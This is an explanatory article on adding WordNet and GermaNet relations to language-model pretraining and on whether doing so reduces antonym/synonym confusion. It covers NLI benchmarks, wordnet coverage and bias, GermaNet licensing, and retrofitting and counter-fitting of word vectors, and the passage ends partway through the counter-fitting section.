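# Adding WordNet and GermaNet knowledge to language-model pretraining, and its effect on antonym and synonym errors

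## Why models trained on text confuse antonyms with synonyms

WordNet is a database of English words that lexicographers built by hand. It groups words that share a meaning, such as *big* and *large*, and records relations such as *little* being the opposite of *big* and *animal* being a more general term for *dog*. GermaNet is its German counterpart. Language models learn word meanings from patterns in large amounts of text, where nobody marks which words are opposites. Since about 2019, researchers have tried feeding relations from these databases into a model during or after its training, an approach called knowledge injection.

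Researchers add WordNet and GermaNet knowledge to pretraining largely because of a long-standing complaint that models trained only on text treat antonyms (words of opposite meaning) much like synonyms (words of the same meaning). Such a model might take "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed" to make the same claim. If adding this knowledge raises a test score, the model may be confusing antonyms with synonyms less often, or the score may have risen for another reason. Telling which requires some knowledge of how these models learn and what the tests contain.

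### Predicting hidden words

Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that represent each word of a sentence as a list of numbers and recompute the lists layer by layer. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes some of the other words' numbers into each word's list, so *bank* gets different numbers beside *river* than beside *loan*. The list computed for a word in its sentence is called the word's hidden state. Older systems had only static word vectors, which gave each word one fixed list regardless of the sentence.

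Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out the training recipe that many injection methods start from. Their larger model had 24 layers and 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by the standards of 2026. Its training text came to about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Training repeats four steps:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picks 15% of them at random.
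2. It overwrites 80% of the picked tokens with a marker that stands for "hidden", replaces another 10% with random tokens and leaves the last 10% alone. (The mixture exists because the marker never turns up when people later use the model.)
3. The model computes a hidden state at each picked position and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. An optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly so that the original token becomes more probable. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is −log *p*(original token).

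This is called masked language modelling, and the whole first phase of general training is called pretraining. BERT was also pretrained to classify whether one sentence had really followed another. GPT models instead predict each word from the words to its left. The difference between masked and next-word prediction hardly matters for antonyms, because both train the model to predict which word fits the context.

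### Two words for one slot

Take the sentence "The soup was too ___ to eat." Some writers put *hot* in the gap and some put *cold*. If the split in the training text is 60 to 40, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so good training makes both of them likely. What this does to the words' vectors follows from the arithmetic of step 3. The score of a candidate word is the product of the hidden state *h* with a vector *v* for that word, plus a constant, and the ratio of two probabilities is therefore

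*p*(hot) / *p*(cold) = *k* · exp(*h* · (*v*_hot − *v*_cold)),

where *k* is fixed for the pair. Suppose both words fit about equally well in most contexts. Then the ratio barely moves while *h* varies a great deal, and that can only happen if the difference between the two vectors is small in the directions along which *h* varies. The vectors end up close together. The same reasoning pulls *big* toward *large*. Closeness thus means that two words fit the same places, which is true of equivalents and opposites alike.

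Models trained on text confused antonyms with synonyms before transformers existed. *Pattern-based Distinction of Paradigmatic Relations for German Nouns, Verbs, Adjectives*, by Schulte im Walde and Köper, illustrates the problem with a person who loves or hates the cat, where the two verbs occur in identical contexts.

However, some contexts favour one opposite over the other. "The soup burned my tongue because it was too ___" strongly favours *hot* over *cold*, and a model has to learn this to predict well. Learning from context should therefore make a model treat opposites as similar but not identical, and how similar has to be measured.

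Text also carries a second kind of evidence, in the words that stand between two opposites when both occur in a sentence. To test this evidence, Schulte im Walde and Köper drew 99 nouns, 99 verbs and 99 adjectives from GermaNet and asked crowd workers for antonyms, synonyms and more general terms of each. They then collected the word sequences that linked the members of each pair in some 1.5 billion words of German web text. For each relation, they averaged the sequence counts of the training pairs, and they assigned each test pair to the relation with the nearest average. This simple method distinguished antonyms from synonyms with 78.79% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common relation. The test was small (52 correct out of 66 pairs), and a pair with no usable linking sequence got no prediction. Still, the linking words do carry a signal, and it is spread over many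 sequences. Rare and unreliable ones helped too, and filtering them out brought no significant gain.

How special is the company that opposites keep? Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, compared 383 antonym pairs from WordNet with 2,741 synonym pairs, with pairs of general and specific terms, with pairs of wholes and parts, and with 10,000 unrelated pairs. Their text was 17.7 million sentences of American English. To measure how strongly two words attract each other they used the score

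*G*² = 2 Σ *O* log(*O* / *E*),

in which the sum runs over four kinds of sentence (containing both words, only the first, only the second, neither), *O* is the observed number of such sentences and *E* the number to expect if the words were independent. Two words that each occur in 1,000 of a million sentences should meet by chance in one. The further the real counts depart from chance, the higher the score.

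| | Mean *G*², antonyms | Mean *G*², synonyms | Words apart, antonyms | Words apart, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 11,144 | 628 | 15 | 25 |
| Verbs | 915 | 164 | 18 | 25 |
| Adjectives | 2,309 | 120 | 14 | 17 |
| Adverbs | 1,471 | 128 | 11 | 20 |

Two pairs, *child* with *parent* and *man* with *woman*, each score above 100,000 and inflate the noun average, but the gap appears in every part of speech. More than 90% of the antonym pairs that co-occur significantly also have a preferred order, and the more frequent word comes first slightly more often. On average, the more frequent word of an antonym pair has one partner (*hot* pairs with *cold* but not *chill*), while in synonym pairs it has 1.7.

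Cao and colleagues connect this to antonymy bias, the tendency of pretrained models of all sizes to be much better at naming a word's antonym than at naming words related to it in other ways. Models can have this bias and still confuse antonyms with synonyms. To produce *cold* when prompted with *hot*, a model needs only a strong association between the words, which is common in ordinary text. To work out that hot soup is not cold soup, it must represent that the two exclude each other. Cao and colleagues warn that sentence-completion tests may reward the association as a shortcut. Their evidence is about text in one balanced corpus that no model in the study trained on, so the link to model behaviour remains a hypothesis.

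### Fine-tuning and the inference tests

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a particular task by training it further on labelled examples. For a task on sentence pairs, Devlin and colleagues join the two sentences into one sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. The final hidden state at the front marker, *C*, summarizes the pair. Multiplying *C* by a new matrix *W*, with one row per label, gives a score for each label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training then adjusts *W* and all the pretrained parameters, usually for about three passes over the data. Fine-tuning can therefore also teach the model to recognize opposite meanings when the labels depend on them.

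Natural language inference (NLI) is the task that depends most on telling antonyms from synonyms. A model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, conflicts with it or does neither. The crowd-worker instructions in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) include a good set of examples for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

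- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Word relations explain part of this example. *Animals* follows from *dogs* because it is the more general term. But the contradiction depends on *running* and *sitting*, which are incompatible though no dictionary lists them as antonyms.

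The resulting dataset, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. The premises are photo captions, and about 2,500 workers wrote a hypothesis for each label without seeing the photo. Tying both sentences to one scene makes it clear that they describe the same event. This matters because "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label, and the majority of the five labels, including the original writer's, determined the final one. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs.

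Captions are mostly simple sentences about visible things. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected a second dataset, MNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. The training data covers only five of the ten. Test scores are called "matched" on those five and "mismatched" on the other five. Annotators agreed as often as they had on SNLI, but a strong model of the day that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored only about 72% on MNLI.

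In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) sorted contradictions by cause, calling two sentences contradictory when both are very unlikely to be true at once. Antonyms (for example, capital punishment as a *catalyst* for crime or a *deterrent* to it) accounted for 15.0% of the 80 contradictions in one inference dataset and 9.2% of the 131 they gathered from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, or about a dozen pairs in each set. In the second set, mismatched numbers (29.0%), subtler contrasts of wording (21.4%) and negation (17.6%) were all more common.

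They also rated antonym contradictions as relatively easy, because a list of opposites from WordNet helps a lot when the two sentences are otherwise alike. If a third of the pairs in a balanced dataset are contradictions and antonyms cause 9 to 15% of those, perfect knowledge of antonyms would matter for roughly 3 to 5% of the pairs. A model that already gets most of those right has less to gain. The shares in SNLI and MNLI may differ, but a ten-point gain from antonym knowledge alone would be hard to believe.

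Wordnets had already helped on such data before transformers arrived. Bowman and colleagues ran an existing inference system on a two-label version of SNLI, with and without the system's lexical resources, which included WordNet. Accuracy rose from 72.2% without them to 75.0% with them. The richer version also used features of sentence structure, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from word relations.

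### GLUE and its scores

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines MNLI with eight other English tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a film review is favourable. It became the usual benchmark for models of BERT's generation, and its main score is an average over all nine tasks. Devlin and colleagues' larger BERT model scored 86.7% on matched MNLI and 80.5 overall, compared with an overall score of 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT of the time.

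Several scores feed into that average, and they behave differently:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It flatters lazy models when the labels are uneven. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, a model that always answers "no contradiction" is right two times in three.
- F1 guards against this. Precision *P* is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, recall *R* is the share of real cases it catches, and F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The lazy model catches nothing and scores zero for contradictions.
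- Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1. Pearson's measures how nearly two sets of numbers lie on a straight line, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. GLUE applies both to a task where models rate how similar two sentences are.
- The Matthews coefficient does the same job for two uneven classes, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and a variant written *R*₃ extends it to three labels. GLUE reports all of these multiplied by 100.

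The GLUE average is a crude measure of how well a model handles antonyms. MNLI is the only one of the nine tasks with a separate label for contradiction, so a model with injected lexical knowledge can raise its average just by getting better at grammar or sentiment.

Wang and colleagues created a more detailed test, a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples that specialists wrote by hand and tagged with the linguistic phenomena involved. Human experts reach an *R*₃ of 0.80 on it, and the best of the pre-BERT baselines reached 0.28. Of the examples, 368 are tagged "lexical semantics", and about a hundred of those are contradictions. Antonyms have no category of their own. The nearest categories are "lexical entailment", which includes both *dog* and *animal* and *dog* and *cat*, and "morphological negation", for pairs like *affordable* and *unaffordable*. A gain on lexical semantics suggests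 better handling of word meaning in general, but it may not come from antonyms such as *hot* and *cold*.

Negation caused a further difficulty for word lists on the same set. Replacing a word with a more general one normally preserves truth (a dog is an animal), but negation reverses the direction, so "no animals" implies "no dogs" but "no dogs" does not imply "no animals". Some of the baseline models recognized such substitutions but predicted the entailment in the wrong direction.

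### What went wrong in German

*A Linguistic Investigation of Machine Learning based Contradiction Detection Models* (Pielka, Rode and colleagues, 2022) examines the errors of a fine-tuned transformer and makes one of the clearest cases for using WordNet or GermaNet. The model was trained for contradiction detection, a two-label version of NLI that merges "entailment" and "neutral" into "no contradiction".

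They used two German datasets. One contained 100,000 training pairs and all the validation and test pairs from SNLI, machine-translated with DeepL. About a third of the pairs are contradictions, according to the Lamarr Institute's *Contradiction detection in the German language*, which describes the group's earlier work. The translation was good enough overall but had artefacts, and photo captions are very different from online arguments.

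The group built the other dataset from news, tweets, employer ratings, game reviews and product reviews. Six annotators wrote hypotheses for 10,000 of these texts. For about 31,000 further examples, a program paired existing texts by topic and similarity, and the annotators only chose the label. After exclusions, the group split the remaining 40,589 pairs 60-20-20 into training, validation and test data.

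For the 2022 study, the group fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on each dataset and then read through its mistakes. XLM-RoBERTa is a transformer pretrained by masked language modelling on 100 languages. Pucknat, Pielka and Sifa (2021), in *Detecting Contradictions in German Text*, had compared four types of model on the translated SNLI data and found it clearly the best, though none of the four carried over well to a different German test set.

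The model made errors on incomplete or ungrammatical sentences, long passages, negations distant from the words they negated, technical and rare terms, and metaphors. It also made errors on antonyms and words with several meanings, especially when their meaning depended on context. In one example, the premise reports demonstrators struggling with smoke and fog, and the hypothesis reports police using tear gas. The model answered "contradiction" where the annotators saw none. In another, the premise is a negative review of a bed sheet and the hypothesis is "Fits perfectly!" The model again answered "contradiction", perhaps because one text is a complaint and the other is praise, though a sheet can fit well and still feel like plastic.

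The worst problem, in their judgement, was local prepositions, the words for *in*, *on*, *next to* and *under*. They wrote the test pair "Tim sits next to the bathtub" and "Tim washes himself" and labelled it a contradiction, but the model did not. The prediction stayed the same when they swapped in other local prepositions and when they added that a woman was washing herself meanwhile. Their label is open to dispute, since a person beside a bathtub could be washing at the basin. But the model evidently makes little use of the preposition, since its prediction never changed.

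The study provides little evidence about antonyms. Pielka and colleagues did not count errors per phenomenon, so their claim that prepositions have the "greatest error rate" is not based on a measured rate. Of the four errors they print in full, three are false alarms and none depends on a pair of opposites. They acknowledged the gap and named as a next step a quantitative analysis of how often the classifier fails on samples that show a given phenomenon.

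They proposed several remedies but tested none of them in the paper. They suggested adding pretraining tasks such as labelling parts of speech, and using WordNet or GermaNet to supply knowledge of antonyms and synonyms. They also suggested pretraining on formalised knowledge, meaning simplified training examples, some generated by rule, for the types of contradiction that the model gets wrong. For metaphors and rare terms, they recommended fine-tuning on texts from the relevant field. Adding WordNet or GermaNet would not address the error they considered most serious, even if it helped with antonyms, because neither database covers prepositions.

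Three questions apply to every method of adding wordnet knowledge to a model. The first is whether the method encodes opposition. A training signal that only marks *hot* and *cold* as related repeats what co-occurrence already provides, and one that draws all related words together could make the confusion worse. The second is whether its developers tested it on antonyms and synonyms, because an MNLI or GLUE score alone doesn't show which pairs improved. The third is whether a fair baseline gained as much. These methods often add training steps, text or parameters along with the wordnet, and a model given those without the word relations might have improved just as much.

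## What WordNet and GermaNet contain and leave out

Adding a database's knowledge to pretraining can teach a model about opposites only if the database lists them. WordNet and GermaNet both do, though they list far fewer opposites than other relations. Training pairs generated from either database also include its rare word meanings and mistakes, and lack whatever it leaves out.

### From a word to its senses and relations

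The basic unit of both databases is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. A word with several meanings belongs to several synsets. WordNet 3.0, the version most researchers use, has about 155,000 words in about 117,000 synsets. The main links connect specific synsets to more general ones. *Animal* is a hypernym (more general term) of *dog*, and *dog* is a hyponym (more specific term) of *animal*. *Dog* and *cat* are co-hyponyms because both are hyponyms of *animal*.

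Mircea and Cheung (2023), in *BALAUR*, trained a language model to learn WordNet relations alongside its usual task. Their treatment of *dog* shows how an entry becomes training data:

1. The program looks up *dog* and finds several senses, among them the pet and the hot dog.
2. It follows the hypernym link from each sense. The pet leads to *canine* and the hot dog to *sausage*.
3. It keeps climbing, up to three links in all, and so reaches *animal*.
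4. It attaches everything it has found to the word *dog*.

Ordinary text doesn't say which sense of a word the writer meant, so a program has to either guess the sense or accept them all. If it accepts them all, the model learns that *canine*, *animal* and *sausage* are all more general terms for *dog*, whatever sentence the word appears in.

According to WordNet's *wninput.5*, a manual page on the format in which lexicographers enter data, a "semantic" link such as hypernymy holds for every word in the two synsets it joins. Antonymy is normally a "lexical" link, which holds only between particular words. For example, the lexicographers record that *hot* is the opposite of *cold*, but this link does not apply to the other words in either synset.

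WordNet also has no hypernyms for adjectives. Its lexicographers arrange them around pairs of opposites instead, such as *hot* and *cold*, the example Encyclopedia.pub gives. "Similar to" links connect *steaming* to *hot* and *chilly* to *cold*. *Steaming* has no antonym of its own, but it has what WordNet's glossary, *WNGLOSS* (2006), lists as an indirect antonym, which a program can find by going through *hot*. This matters for inference because steaming soup and chilly soup exclude each other, just as hot and cold soup do, and a program that copies only the direct pairs will miss that.

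GermaNet, which the University of Tübingen has been developing since 1997, lists several senses of the noun *Stück*, including a piece of something, a piece of music (with the synonyms *Musikstück* and *Komposition*) and a stage play (with *Bühnenstück* and *Theaterstück*). It places the musical sense below *Kunstwerk*, a work of art, and above *Trio*. In a sentence such as "The *Stück* lasts two hours", the word could mean either the play or the piece of music, and a program that doesn't pick a sense will treat *Komposition* and *Theaterstück* as equally good synonyms.

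German adjectives do have hypernyms in GermaNet, which gives a program another way to find opposites. For *Designing a Database of GermaNet-based Semantic Relation Pairs involving Coherent Mini-Networks*, Scheible and Schulte im Walde wrote a program that collects a word's neighbours. It found no direct antonym for *fix* ("quick"). It went up to the hypernym *schnell* ("fast"), across to the antonym *langsam* ("slow") and down to *schleppend* ("sluggish").

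The University of Tübingen's *Relations in GermaNet* gives tests for antonymy from EuroWordNet, a project that connected wordnets of several languages. Two nouns are antonyms if they are kinds of the same thing and one is the opposite of the other. Love and hate, for example, are both emotions. Two verbs must fit a sentence like "If she borrows something, she does not lend it" and share a hypernym. The hypernym requirement rules out pairs like *eat* and *sleep*, which don't happen at the same time but aren't opposites.

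Antonyms share a hypernym, so they are close together in the hierarchy. *Love* and *hate*, for example, are only two links apart. Any method that converts distance in the network into similarity will therefore treat antonyms as similar, the same mistake that learning from text encourages. Only the explicit antonym link identifies them as opposites. That link is easy to find in GermaNet's files, which label lexical relations differently from relations between synsets.

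### Few opposites, many general terms

The number of pairs a wordnet yields depends heavily on how they are extracted. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, kept nearly everything. Cao and colleagues, in the co-occurrence study, filtered WordNet strictly, dropping multi-word expressions, names, very rare words, pairs with more than one relation and hypernyms more than two links away. Scheible and Schulte im Walde counted the relations in GermaNet 6.0, an old release.

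| | Li and Sethy, WordNet | Cao and colleagues, WordNet, filtered | Scheible and Schulte im Walde, GermaNet 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 6,617 | 383 | 1,587 |
| Synonyms | 237,937 | 2,741 | no count |
| Hypernyms | 753,086 | 18,517 | 74,945 |
| Co-hyponyms | 3,674,700 | no count | no count |
| Hypernyms per antonym | 114 | 48 | 47 |

Part of the imbalance arises because a program can turn one link between synsets into many word pairs. The synset for *animal* also contains *animate being*, *beast*, *brute*, *creature* and *fauna*, so one hypernym link to it from a synset of two words gives twelve pairs, whereas an antonym link gives one. Chains of hypernyms give further pairs, since a dog is a canine and a canine is an animal, but the opposite of a word's opposite is the word itself. Li and Sethy's hypernym pairs outnumber WordNet's synsets by more than six to one, so their count probably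 includes both kinds of expansion.

The most obvious problem with using WordNet pairs to fix antonym errors is that few of them are antonyms. Only about one in 820 of the pairs Li and Sethy extracted is a pair of opposites, counting the hyponym pairs, which are the hypernym pairs reversed. Synonyms outnumber antonyms 36 to 1. About two thirds of the pairs are co-hyponyms, and most of the rest link a general term to a specific one. A model trained on pairs drawn at random from this set would mostly learn which words belong to the same category, and a better score afterwards would more likely reflect that than a better understanding of opposites such as *hot* and *cold*.

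Keeping the relations separate and giving each the same weight in training gives the antonyms more influence, but it doesn't add new ones. The model trains on the same few thousand pairs repeatedly and may memorise them without learning what opposites have in common. Testing it on opposites that weren't used as training pairs can show whether this has happened.

The imbalance between antonym and hypernym links also makes the shortage of antonyms look somewhat worse than it is. Most words have no opposite, while nearly every noun has a hypernym, so even a complete list of antonyms would be short. Many of the recorded antonym pairs are everyday words, which matter most in ordinary sentences. But these words are also the most frequent in a model's training text, so the database probably has the best antonym coverage where the model benefits least from it.

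Antonyms are also unevenly spread across parts of speech. Of the 383 antonym pairs that Cao and colleagues kept, 192 are adjectives, 97 nouns, 74 verbs and 20 adverbs. Scheible and Schulte im Walde sampled 99 adjectives, 99 verbs and 99 nouns from GermaNet. Their program looked for an antonym of each word, first at the word itself and then among its synonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms and co-hyponyms. It found one for 74 adjectives, 48 verbs and 36 nouns. An injection method restricted to nouns, such as Mircea and Cheung's, therefore leaves out most antonyms.

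Neither database marks which co-hyponyms exclude one another. Co-hyponyms often contradict each other, as the Pacific and the Atlantic do in the example of the sunken boat. But a teacher can be a musician, although both words fall under *person*. Treating all co-hyponyms as contradictions therefore produces a large amount of training data but mislabels many compatible pairs.

### Words and relations that are missing

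WordNet's 155,000 words are a small part of English, which has between 600,000 and a million words by the estimates cited in *WN-BERT* (Barbouch, Verberne and Verhoef, 2021). For a model, the important figure is the share of words in test sentences that WordNet covers. Barbouch and colleagues measured this share on four of the GLUE tasks because they wanted to add WordNet information to BERT as it read its input.

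Barbouch and colleagues used two existing tools that convert WordNet into vectors. Path2vec gives each synset a vector, so that synsets a short path apart get similar vectors. Wnet2vec gives each word a single vector based on its links, with all its senses merged. The vectors published by the tools' developers covered 27.6% of the words in the test data for path2vec and 24.5% for wnet2vec. Barbouch and colleagues then retrained both sets of vectors on the whole of WordNet. They also made the wnet2vec lookup fall back on a word's base form, so that *dogs* would find *dog*. Coverage rose to 42.2% for path2vec and 56.1% for wnet2vec.

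Base forms alone accounted for about half of wnet2vec's gain and had already raised the published version to 40.0%. Much of the remaining text is words like *the* and *of*, which WordNet leaves out by design. On the parts of speech that WordNet covers, the retrained tools reached 67.4% and 88.0%. Missing vocabulary is therefore a modest problem if the lookup is done carefully.

The gap in path2vec is more serious for antonyms. Even after retraining, it had vectors for 75,000 noun synsets and 13,000 verb synsets. It had none for adjectives or adverbs, because no hypernym path connects them. Half of the antonym pairs in the filtered WordNet list are adjectives, so a model that gets its WordNet knowledge from path2vec receives none about pairs such as *hot* and *cold*.

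Relations are also missing, and in larger proportions than words. In *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, presented at the Global Wordnet Conference in January 2025, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024) compared WordNet with people's answers to prompts such as "a ___ is the opposite of a ___", with the first noun filled in. The 40 sentence patterns covered six relations, including antonymy, synonymy, hypernymy and part-whole relations. Forty-eight crowd workers in four English-speaking countries took part, four per item, and their answers yielded 28,494 triplets of word, relation and word.

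More than 60% of the triplets had no direct link in WordNet. For hypernyms, WordNet's direct link matched people's answer in only 8% of cases, or about 24% when indirect links are counted. For example, people say that a dog is an animal, skipping *canine*. Path length in WordNet was also only weakly correlated with how often people gave an answer, with a rank correlation of −0.09 for hypernyms and −0.18 for hyponyms.

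In a smaller share of cases, 20% of the synonym triplets and 4% of the antonym triplets, WordNet has a link that disagrees with the answer. When people call two words synonyms, lexicographers have often recorded one as the more general term. Opposites are rarely confused with other relations, and the exceptions tend to involve words with two senses. Most people consider *day* and *night* opposites, but WordNet lists *night* as a part of *day*, which is correct for the 24-hour day.

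This is fairly good news for antonym repair, since the few noun opposites in WordNet seem reliable. But the test covered only nouns, and Cao and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over to adjectives. The workers also saw each word without context, and some of the antonym patterns were loose. Any incompatible noun fits "It is a ___ so it is not a ___", so a *cat* offered for *dog* would count as an antonym missing from WordNet. The true share of missing opposites is therefore probably lower than the raw figure.

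### False relations, fine senses and bias

Mircea and Cheung manually inspected the pairs they had extracted and found many that readers would reject. For example, their software matched *cat* to the cat-o'-nine-tails, which made a cat a kind of whip. It also matched *cat* to computerized tomography (the CAT scan) and *in* to indium, Indiana and inch.

They first tried dropping every word of three letters or fewer. That removed too many important concepts, so they dropped only words of one or two letters, which kept *cat*. They also removed common function words, anything that wasn't purely alphabetical, and several noisy categories of noun, such as shapes and quantities. This kind of cleaning reduces coverage, and researchers rarely report how much bad data remains.

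Other relations are true but useless in most sentences. *Chair* can mean a professorship, which is a kind of position, and *situation* is a synonym for that sense of *position*, so *chair* becomes a more specific term for *situation*. Because of the idiom "taking a crack at something", *crack* is a kind of endeavour. WordNet's lexicographers split meanings finely, and a program that accepts every sense of a word weights rare senses the same as common ones. GermaNet should suffer less from this, because its lexicographers have guidelines to keep the number of senses to a minimum and to consult ordinary print dictionaries when in doubt.

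GermaNet's guidelines put the masculine and feminine forms of a job title in one synset, so *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* (a male and a female teacher) count as synonyms, while *Mann* and *Frau* (man and woman) get separate synsets. This is sensible for many purposes, but it can cause errors in inference tests. A sentence about a *Lehrerin* usually doesn't follow from the same sentence about a *Lehrer*, and a model that has learned to treat the two words as equivalent would wrongly infer that it does.

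Antonyms are especially sensitive to context. The opposite of *old* is *young* for a person and *new* for a car. Bajtarević (2022), in a thesis on adjectives in the Open English WordNet (a maintained successor to the original), draws on recent linguistic work to argue that antonymy holds between concepts and not between words. If that is right, a list of fixed word pairs cannot fully represent antonymy, however long it is. A model would still have to learn from sentences in which contexts the words in a listed pair conflict.

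Wordnets also contain social bias. Among the more specific terms for *man*, Mircea and Cheung found *bachelor*, *officer* and *gallant*, and for *woman*, *mistress*, *nurse* and *tease*. They deleted the associations they noticed, but bias through omission is harder to catch because someone has to notice that a harmless relation exists for one group but not another. The original WordNet has had few updates, so such choices persist. Mircea and Cheung recommended the Open English WordNet for later work, mainly for its coverage.

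### GermaNet's size, licence and use in transformers

GermaNet now has more synsets than WordNet. Release 20.0, dated 18 November 2025 on the University of Tübingen's *GermaNet* (2025) page, has 179,438 synsets and 231,500 lexical units (words in one particular sense). It has 194,367 relations between synsets and 13,602 lexical relations, not counting synonymy. The lexical relations include antonyms but also links such as the one from *financial* to *finance*, so there are fewer than 13,602 antonym links. Since release 19.0 the lexicographers have added about 5,000 relations between synsets but only 256 lexical ones, so antonyms remain scarce. GermaNet covers nouns, verbs and adjectives but not adverbs.

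Unlike WordNet, GermaNet isn't freely downloadable. The University of Tübingen's *License Agreements for GermaNet* lists three kinds of licence. Academic institutions pay nothing but must sign an agreement and describe their project. Companies need a research and development licence for internal work, or a commercial one if they want to sell or distribute something based on the data.

GermaNet's academic license could be an obstacle to publishing a model trained on its data. Under the University of Tübingen's *GermaNet Data Academic Research License Agreement* for release 19.0, a licensee may not distribute and market any derived product, or give third parties the data in a form from which they could reconstruct it. The agreement defines a derived product broadly but doesn't mention trained models, so a research group could reasonably worry about releasing a model's weights.

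There are free alternatives, and edu-sharing's *GermaNet vs. Other Wordnet Alternatives*, an undated comparison from an educational software project, describes two:

- OdeNet has about 36,000 synsets. Its makers built it automatically from open German sources, and it contains some mistakes, especially in the relations.
- The "Inferred German Wordnet" has 120,000 synsets, which the project itself produced by machine-translating the English WordNet. It has trouble with idioms and contains few German compounds.

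Adjectives in the other two resources lack the hypernym links that GermaNet has, so neither resource connects *fix* ("quick") through *schnell* ("fast") to *langsam* ("slow"). The project judged GermaNet the best of the three but advised starting with the translated resource because GermaNet's licence costs were uncertain.

No published transformer seems to have been pretrained with GermaNet, although a small or obscure one may exist. Pielka and colleagues recommended the idea in 2022 but did not try it in that study. Li and Sethy, Barbouch and colleagues, and Mircea and Cheung all used the English WordNet. Schulte im Walde and Köper's work on German antonyms took its test words from GermaNet and did not use a transformer.

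Adding GermaNet to pretraining raises two difficulties that are milder in English. GermaNet contains only base forms, so a program has to reduce *langsamen* or *langsames* to *langsam* before looking the word up. More than half of its entries are compounds like *Theaterstück*, which language models often split into several tokens. Mircea and Cheung's method attaches relations only to single-token words, so it would probably exclude much of GermaNet.

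## Moving static word vectors apart and together

Before transformers, most language systems used static word vectors. Researchers trained these vectors on text as usual, then edited them with knowledge from a wordnet, which took little computation. The edits moved synonyms close together and, in later versions, antonyms far apart. Methods for transformers later reused the word pairs, the tests and some of the loss functions from this work.

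Two word vectors are usually called close when their cosine similarity is high. The cosine similarity of vectors *a* and *b* is *a* · *b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### A test of similarity

Most papers on these methods report a score on *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014), a set of 999 word pairs built to separate similarity from association. Coffee and cups, for example, go together but have little in common. On the most popular earlier test, however, *coffee* and *cup* scored 6.8 out of 10, higher than *car* and *train*. That test's instructions also told annotators to count antonyms as similar, so a model did not lose points for placing *hot* beside *cold*.

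For SimLex-999, 500 residents of the United States rated the similarity of 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as examples of synonyms, and *car* and *tyre* as related but not similar. Of the 999 pairs, 900 came from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that occurred to them, so many pairs are strongly associated, including some opposites. A model's score is the Spearman correlation between its cosine similarities and the human ratings. The average correlation between two annotators' ratings is 0.67. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory lists a score of 0.37 for word2vec, a standard static model trained on a billion words of Wikipedia.

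SimLex-999 is not purely an antonym test, since a model can also improve by rating *car* and *tyre* lower.

### Retrofitting

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, treated the resource as a network with a link between every two related words. Their method, retrofitting, looks for new vectors *q* that minimise

Σᵢ [ αᵢ |*q*ᵢ − *q̂*ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ|² ],

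where *q̂*ᵢ is the original vector of word *i* and *j* runs over the words linked to it. The α part keeps a word near its starting point, and the β part draws it toward its neighbours. With the weights they chose, each update moves a word to the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its neighbours. If *cheap* starts at (0.8, 0.6) and its only neighbour, *inexpensive*, is at (1, 0), the first update puts *cheap* at (0.9, 0.3). Ten rounds are enough, and a network of 100,000 words takes about five seconds.

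Adjusting GloVe vectors (another standard static set) with WordNet's synonyms raised their accuracy on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from 89.7% to 94.8%. Sentiment classification improved by 0.7 points, but accuracy on grammatical analogies such as *walking* to *walked* fell from 67.0% to 54.6%, so the edit damaged some of the grammatical information the vectors had learned from text. In German, retrofitting vectors to an automatically built multilingual wordnet raised their score on 65 noun pairs from 53.4 to 60.3 (correlation times 100).

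Retrofitting's objective has no term for antonyms. When the network includes hypernyms, retrofitting can even make antonyms harder to tell from synonyms, because opposites that share a hypernym, such as *love* and *hate*, both move toward it.

### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, added the missing push. They were building dialogue systems for restaurant search, where confusing *cheap* with *expensive* gives the user the wrong restaurant. Their method takes lexical constraints, meaning word pairs with a known relation, and measures distance as *d* = 1 − cosine similarity. Its loss has three terms, in which a prime marks a vector after the change:

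- **Antonym repel:** Σ max(0, 1 − *d*(*u*′, *w*′)) over all antonym pairs. The term reaches zero when two antonyms stand at a right angle.
- **Synonym attract:** Σ max(0, *d*(*u*′, *w*′) − 0) over all synonym pairs. It reaches zero only when two synonyms point in exactly the same direction.
- **Vector space preservation:** Σ max(0, *d*(*i*′, *j*′) − *d*(*i*, *j*)) over every word *i* and every word *j* that was originally within a distance of 0.2 of it. The term grows when old neighbours drift apart and ignores those that move closer.

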